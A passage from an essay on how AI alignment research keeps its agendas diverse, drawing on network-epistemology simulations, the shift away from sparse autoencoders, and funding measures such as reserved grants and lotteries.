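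The shift can also be explained without misleading evidence, because language models gave researchers something to experiment on and AI companies hired people to do it. A student choosing between agendas in 2023 could get results from a chatbot in an afternoon or spend a year on a definition. Many would have chosen the chatbot even if nobody had published anything discouraging about agent foundations. Whether they were right depends on how much experiments on current models reveal about much more capable ones, which is still disputed.

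Defenders of agent foundations can reasonably say that it has never had a decisive test, but this also makes their case harder to judge. If good theoretical work usually looks unimpressive to outsiders and may take decades to produce useful results, a funder can't easily distinguish it from work that never will. In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's work on reliable agents would be very helpful at about 10%. Dewey still favoured supporting some of it, partly because few others would. Small, continuing support keeps an approach alive without requiring anyone to see less evidence.

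### Researchers who don't build on one another

Soares has also complained that alignment researchers don't "stack", which is hard to reconcile with premature consensus. If they did, quadrupling a team of skilled researchers would let it finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person capable of leading research sets off in a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes don't speed each other up, and a third leader's programme doesn't speed up either of theirs. Assistants and good support might make one leader twice as fast. Soares considers this lack of stacking normal for a young field, but worries that adding people won't bring a solution much sooner.

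He illustrates the worry with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years, so ten leaders take as long as one. Some readers objected that nobody knows in advance which approach will be quick. If each approach takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any year, the first of n independent approaches succeeds after an average of 30/n years, which is three years for ten leaders.

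The truth could easily lie between these. If every approach needs at least m years of groundwork and then a random further time averaging r years, the expected wait is

$$m+\frac{r}{n}$$

If the groundwork takes 15 years and finding an approach that works takes one leader another 15 on average, the total is 30 years for one leader, 16.5 for ten and just over 15 for a hundred. Trying more approaches saves a lot of time at first, but only people who build on each other's results could shorten the groundwork.

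Early alignment researchers were more like Zollman's stubborn researchers than his hasty ones, who agree too soon. Christiano and the researchers who wrote MIRI's agenda communicated freely and knew one another's work well, but they still pursued different approaches. MIRI had even published some of Christiano's work.

But Soares was describing a handful of research leaders from personal experience, and newcomers may behave differently. A field with ten leaders who never converge can still lose most of its variety if nearly all the newcomers join two of them. Other forum users suggested that the culture was partly to blame, because reinventing an idea is more fun than reading the literature and can earn more karma. If so, researchers need to read each other's work more closely, and reducing communication would make the problem worse.

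### The quicker case of sparse autoencoders

A more recent change of direction looks more like the bandit model. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for reading a model's internal activity. It is meant to re-express the thousands of numbers inside the model at any moment as a few active "features" from a very long list. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to something a person could recognise, such as a place, a topic or an intention to deceive. Anthropic published striking examples in October 2023 and May 2024, and many interpretability groups took up the method.

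In March 2025, only ten months after Anthropic's second set of results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that looks for a single direction in the model's activity. The gap was clearest on kinds of request that hadn't appeared in training. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

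In this case, researchers did try an approach, get bad results and cut back, and the whole subfield heard about it at once. But they had better evidence than a run of bad luck. They had compared the approach with a simple alternative that it should have beaten easily, and other groups had found similar weaknesses on other tasks. The evidence was also limited to particular uses. A tool that is poor at detecting a known danger might still be good at finding dangers that nobody had thought to look for, which a linear probe can't do because someone has to specify what it should detect.

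Researchers also kept testing the method. Anthropic later traced a model's reasoning with closely related tools, and DeepMind released a new collection of sparse autoencoders for its open models in December 2025. So far, therefore, the method hasn't met the fourth requirement.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the groups that dropped sparse autoencoders in 2025 had run their own comparisons and how many had only read about DeepMind's. That count would settle the matter. If most had run their own, the field changed its mind for good reasons. Otherwise, one team's choice of task may have decided what many others worked on, and somebody should repeat the test on a different task before the remaining groups move on.

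## Which measures keep research agendas diverse without isolating researchers?

Funding another team to repeat DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on a different task would keep research on that approach going without hiding evidence from anyone. Cutting links between researchers is only one way to stop a community from agreeing too early. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare the effects of network density with those of community size, strong starting beliefs, adaptive learning methods and weak ties. They find that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources.

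### What extra accuracy costs

The burden of keeping agendas diverse can be measured by counting experiments. A bigger community runs more of them in each round, while a sparsely connected or stubborn one needs more rounds. *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) simulated communities of up to 96 researchers choosing between options that succeeded 50% and 49% of the time. Each researcher made one try per round. After 2,000 rounds, fewer links meant greater accuracy only in communities of eight or fewer. In communities of twelve or more, the best density was about 35% of possible links, or about 16 contacts for each member of a community of 48.

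After 10,000 rounds, the best density for the larger communities had fallen to about 20%, or nine contacts each in a community of 48. Communities of every size had also become more accurate. But those 48 researchers had run 480,000 experiments instead of 96,000, and Jonard and colleagues expect longer runs to bring diminishing gains. The right density therefore depends on how much time a field has, and cutting links might harm a field that has four years even if it would suit one that has twenty.

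Two communities with the same average accuracy can also run very different risks. In communities of 48 people, about 80% on average favoured the better option after 2,000 rounds, whether the community had just enough links to connect everyone or 78% of all possible links. In the sparse communities, most people were usually right and a minority were wrong. In the dense ones everyone agreed, and about one time in four they agreed on the worse option.

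The sparse community is much safer if alignment needs at least one group to keep working on the right approach. But if every AI developer has to use that approach, the dense community is better, because three times in four it ends up with nobody using the wrong one.

### Separate teams with a few links

Jonard and colleagues also divided 96 researchers into close-knit teams and then rewired some of their links at random, which created contacts between teams without changing the total number of links. The first few contacts improved accuracy sharply. Once about a tenth of the links were random, more rewiring added little and eventually reduced accuracy for teams of 12, 16 or 24. Teams of these sizes generally did better than smaller or larger ones.

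With teams of 12, rewiring a tenth of the links leaves each person with about ten contacts inside the team and one outside. A misleading result then reaches one team immediately but only a few people elsewhere. Good results can still spread to other teams, because each team has about a dozen outside contacts.

Who is in each team also matters. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* cites simulations in which diverse starting ideas helped most when like-minded people were linked to each other. Each group could agree while the community as a whole stayed varied. But such groups may become camps that pass on only the evidence they like.

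A field may need separate groups even after it has found the best approach, because the best approach can change. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) models people whose best option changes over time. When conditions in the model change fast enough, people in a network with only strong links do little better in the long run than if they chose at random, because everyone quickly adopts whatever works now and nobody is trying the option that will work next. The best networks in the model have a large, closely connected core and several smaller communities that make different choices and exchange news with the core slowly.

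Alignment researchers face this problem whenever AI companies change how they build models. For example, many researchers now monitor models by reading the models' written reasoning. If new models stopped reasoning in words, the field would need people who had kept studying models' internal activity, even if that method had been less useful until then.

Some alignment programmes try to create groups like these. The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brings in researchers from other disciplines, who are likely to start with different ideas. In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture ran Refine, an incubator for new approaches to alignment. A Conjecture post written for the programme, *no one size fit all epistemic strategy*, argues that methods from physics may not work in other fields. Physicists often guess correctly that an unknown function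 is simple, but the functions behind advanced machine learning may be far more complicated.

The post was for Refine's second blogging day, at the end of the first week of working on ideas. Writing publicly this early brings quick criticism, but it also exposes half-formed ideas to readers who may prefer familiar ones. Mentors can have the same effect. *Maintaining Transient Diversity* also describes an early simulation in which organisations did better when their members were slower to adopt the organisation's beliefs.

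One measure of whether a programme widens the field is how many participants are still pursuing, three years later, an agenda that no established group was working on when they started. The programme should compare this number with the number among similar applicants it narrowly rejected, since some people would have developed unusual agendas anyway. Counting fellows or posts can't show whether the programme widens the field.

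### Copying a better approach instead of the best

Researchers can also keep all their links and be less selective about whom they copy. In most landscape models, people copy the most successful person they can see. A more recent set of simulations compares this with a looser rule, under which people copy a random contact who is doing better than they are. Two communities of 100 people started with identical approaches and links, on a landscape with 20 decisions.

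The community that followed the looser rule improved more slowly but ended up with better approaches. Adding links made the final approaches much worse in the community that copied the best, but the other community still did well.

In the earlier example of three teams studying AI models, copying the best left all of them stuck at three noes, although three yeses would have been better. Under the looser rule, the team that starts with one yes has a 50% chance of copying the team with two yeses instead. If it does, and the teams then work alone for four rounds, it has about an 80% chance of finding the third yes, so the field's chance of finding the best approach is about 40% instead of zero. But if the teams copied each other in every round, the chance would still be zero, because this team would switch to three noes before trying anything. The looser rule was also less reliable in the full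 simulations when people copied in every round.

The main obstacle is that individuals do better by copying the best. In a community where 40% of people followed the looser rule, the others did better early on and still benefited from what the 40% discovered. A young researcher who needs a job next year has the same reason to join the leading agenda.

A fellowship could take some of this risk off newcomers by randomly assigning fellows to agendas that meet its minimum standard. It could also compare the fellows' later work with that of people who chose their own agendas. AI advice tailored to each researcher's project might also keep approaches from converging.

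### Working apart for a while

Researchers don't need to be permanently isolated to explore different ideas. Stafford reports in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* that groups with occasional contact did well in the experiment on finding short routes. Someone found the best route in 44% of trials without contact and 33% of trials with constant contact.

Astronomers on the Event Horizon Telescope project used a similar approach. Four teams produced images of the same black hole, each using its own method and working in isolation until they all met to compare results. The images were similar, which made the astronomers more confident in them, because the teams could not have picked up one another's mistakes.

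Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that these teams all worked on the same question. Their isolation kept their tests independent and was not meant to keep rival theories alive. Alignment researchers need this kind of independence when they check whether a model has hidden goals or whether a safety method works. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 had something like this independence.

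Groups that work apart duplicate some effort, and the approach fails if they never properly compare their results. Before they start, they should agree on a date for the comparison and on what they will report. Otherwise, a group with disappointing results may postpone the comparison, or the groups may measure such different things that nobody can tell who was right.

### Researchers who resist unwelcome evidence

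A community can also stay diverse because its members don't believe everything they read. Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, add confirmation bias to the bandit model. When a researcher sees a colleague's results, she works out how probable they were according to her current beliefs. If this probability is λ, she accepts the results with a probability of

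$$P(\text{accept})=\lambda^{t}$$

where t is her level of intolerance. If t is 0, she accepts everything. If t is 0.5, she accepts results that she considered 5% likely about 22% of the time, and if t is 1, only 5% of the time. She never rejects her own results.

Gabriel and O'Connor found that more intolerant communities settled on the better option more often in every kind of network they tried. The problem was hard because the options differed by only a tenth of a percentage point. This bias made little difference on easy problems, and it always slowed agreement, sometimes dramatically.

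Part of the benefit may come from researchers using less of each other's evidence, rather than from bias. Each batch in these simulations had 1,000 tries, and λ is the probability of the exact number of successes. For an option that succeeds about half the time, even the most likely number has a probability of only about 2.5%. When t is 1, a researcher therefore ignores nearly everything her colleagues report, including results that support her view, much as if she had fewer links to them.

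Gabriel and O'Connor also ran a version without this problem, in which researchers consider only which option the results favour. If t is 1, a researcher who is 80% sure of an option accepts about 80% of the results that favour it and 20% of those that don't. More bias improved accuracy in this version too.

The harm begins when researchers ignore some evidence entirely. In another version, they reject all results whose probability falls below a fixed cutoff. Communities split permanently more often as the cutoff became stricter, and fewer researchers ended up with correct beliefs when it was strict.

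A small chance of accepting unwelcome results is very different from no chance. Someone who accepts each unwelcome result with a probability of 20% will almost certainly accept at least one of the next twenty. If she instead rejects any result she considers less than 25% likely, and she considers these 20% likely, she won't accept any of them, however many she sees.

Wu and O'Connor advise against encouraging stubbornness because it is hard to change deliberately and because scientists who hold out against a sound consensus can damage public trust. The leaders of early alignment research seem to have been stubborn enough already. A research lead can still tolerate people who are slow to change their minds, as long as those people can say in advance what result would persuade them. If a team can't name such a result, more experiments won't settle the disagreement.

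### Waiting until results are solid

Links between researchers may do harm partly because people use them to spread weak claims. *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* (Angere and Olsson, 2017) simulates people who investigate a claim and tell their contacts whether they think it is true. More links generally made the group less accurate, but they could make it more accurate if people spoke only when they were very sure and didn't repeat themselves without new evidence.

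Repetition is harmful because listeners may count the same evidence several times. Suppose a misleading result favours a false claim by three to one. An undecided reader who counts it once will give the claim a credence of 0.75. If three other people repeat the result and she mistakes each repetition for a new finding, her odds rise to 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and her credence to 0.99.

Waiting for certainty also prevents mistakes, but it takes much longer. Suppose each experiment points to the truth 60% of the time. A researcher who announces her conclusion after one experiment is wrong 40% of the time. If she waits until she is at least 95% sure, results on one side have to outnumber those on the other by eight. She is then wrong only about 4% of the time, but she needs an average of 37 experiments. If each takes a month, her colleagues wait about three years for her conclusion.

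Angere and Olsson conclude that young scholars should stop following the usual advice to "publish early, publish often". They also find that their rules involve a trade-off between accuracy and polarization.

Alignment researchers often do the opposite of what Angere and Olsson recommend, as Refine's early blogging days show. For slow conceptual work, a strict rule of publishing only when certain could be worse than the problem it is meant to solve. A researcher who gave up after a year of ambiguous results would never be certain enough to publish, so nobody could check whether she had stopped too soon.

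Avoiding repetition takes much less effort. Forum authors can post tentative findings as long as they link to the original evidence and say whether they have added any new evidence. Readers can then give the evidence the right weight before it is conclusive.

### Money for neglected approaches

Wu and O'Connor's preferred measure changes what people work on without restricting how they share results. Good strategies for bandit problems choose the most promising option most of the time and occasionally try another, often doing so less as evidence accumulates. Individual scientists have little reason to follow such a strategy, but a funder can apply it to a whole field by giving most of its money to the leading approaches and a small, reliable share to others.

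Suppose a funder supports 100 one-year projects at a time and reserves ten for a neglected approach. Projects on the established approach succeed half the time. If the neglected approach succeeds 45% of the time, the field loses half a success a year. If it succeeds 55% of the time and all 100 projects eventually switch to it, the field gains five successes a year.

A small reserve takes a long time to detect a small advantage. After ten years and 100 projects, a neglected approach with a true success rate of 55% would still look worse than the established one about 15% of the time. If its true rate were 70%, the chance of this would be under 2% after three years. The reserve therefore works best when the neglected approach is much better, whereas cutting links most clearly helps in the bandit model when the advantage is very small.

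The funder also has to choose which neglected approaches to support, and experts may disagree about which are promising. Reviewers tend to prefer proposals that look safe and familiar. Wu and O'Connor suggest rejecting the clearly weak proposals, perhaps accepting a few exceptional ones, and holding a lottery for the rest. The lottery could give popular approaches better odds while still giving the others a chance.

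Some researchers can't switch approaches quickly because they need special equipment or years of training. In those cases, it is better to give a few groups long grants than to ask everyone to explore a little. These groups take a career risk for the benefit of the field, since they are less likely to make a discovery that earns them credit. Wu and O'Connor think funders should compensate them for this risk.

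An approach can deserve support even if it really is worse than its rivals. Wu and O'Connor give the example of a new drug that works less well than the standard one but would work extremely well alongside another treatment. If doctors stop studying the drug, they will never find the combination. Similarly, an alignment method that is too weak to use alone might become valuable once someone develops another method that complements it.

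In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant partly to diversify alignment research. MIRI had other donors, so its survival doesn't show whether the grant kept agent foundations research going. Funders could learn more by running a lottery among proposals of similar quality and checking a few years later which agendas still had people working on them. They would also need to coordinate, because if every funder reserves 10% of its budget for the same fashionable alternative, the other alternatives get nothing.

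### What is practical and fair

Wu and O'Connor consider practical ways to reduce communication, such as holding fewer conferences or slowing journal publication, and conclude that the harm would usually outweigh the benefit. They agree with Rosenstock and colleagues that reducing communication would withhold useful data when it is hardest to get. It also conflicts with the norm that academic scientists share their work.

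Wu and O'Connor favour making companies share their research. In the United States, companies perform 75% of research and development and fund 72% of it, so academics and public funders see only part of the evidence. A legal duty to publish everything immediately could discourage companies from doing research, so Wu and O'Connor suggest allowing a delay or offering patent protection.

In alignment research, a delay might also preserve some of the variety that company secrecy creates by accident. The rule would have to cover failures as well as successes, with exceptions for results that could help someone build a dangerous system.

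Wu and O'Connor also recommend recruiting a more varied group of researchers and promoting the work of those the field has overlooked. These measures are cheap and low-risk, and they have other benefits even if they don't widen the range of agendas. Alignment has plenty of room to become more varied, since men heavily outnumbered women in AE Studio's survey.

Measures that prolong disagreement can also help people who want to delay action. Tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. An AI company could fund whichever safety method makes its models look best, then cite scientific disagreement to argue for postponing regulation. Funders should therefore ask who else is paying for a neglected approach, and regulators shouldn't wait for researchers to agree on everything.

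### Choosing a measure

A funder or research lead could use this table to decide what to try and when to stop:

| Measure | When it helps | Cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting links throughout the field | Hard problem, few researchers, little data | Much slower learning | Teams repeat failures that others already know about |
| Separate teams with a few links | Several groups work on the same hard question, or conditions change quickly | Good results spread more slowly | Teams read and cite only their own members |
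| Copying a better approach instead of the best | Many approaches exist and people can easily copy them | Slower early progress, and career risk for those who do it | Nearly all newcomers choose the same agenda |
| Working apart, then comparing | Groups can compare their results afterwards | Duplicated work | Groups postpone the comparison or can't interpret it |
| Tolerating stubborn researchers | Evidence is weak and people change direction readily | Slower agreement, sometimes dramatically | A team can't say what result would change its mind |
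| Sharing only solid, new evidence | People keep repeating weak claims | Long delays and possible polarization | Failed and inconclusive work never appears |
| Reserving money for neglected approaches | An approach could be much better but has few supporters | Some projects on worse approaches | Reserved grants go to work that would have got funding anyway |
| Requiring companies to share research | Companies have evidence that outsiders need | Companies may do less research | Published results are nearly all favourable |
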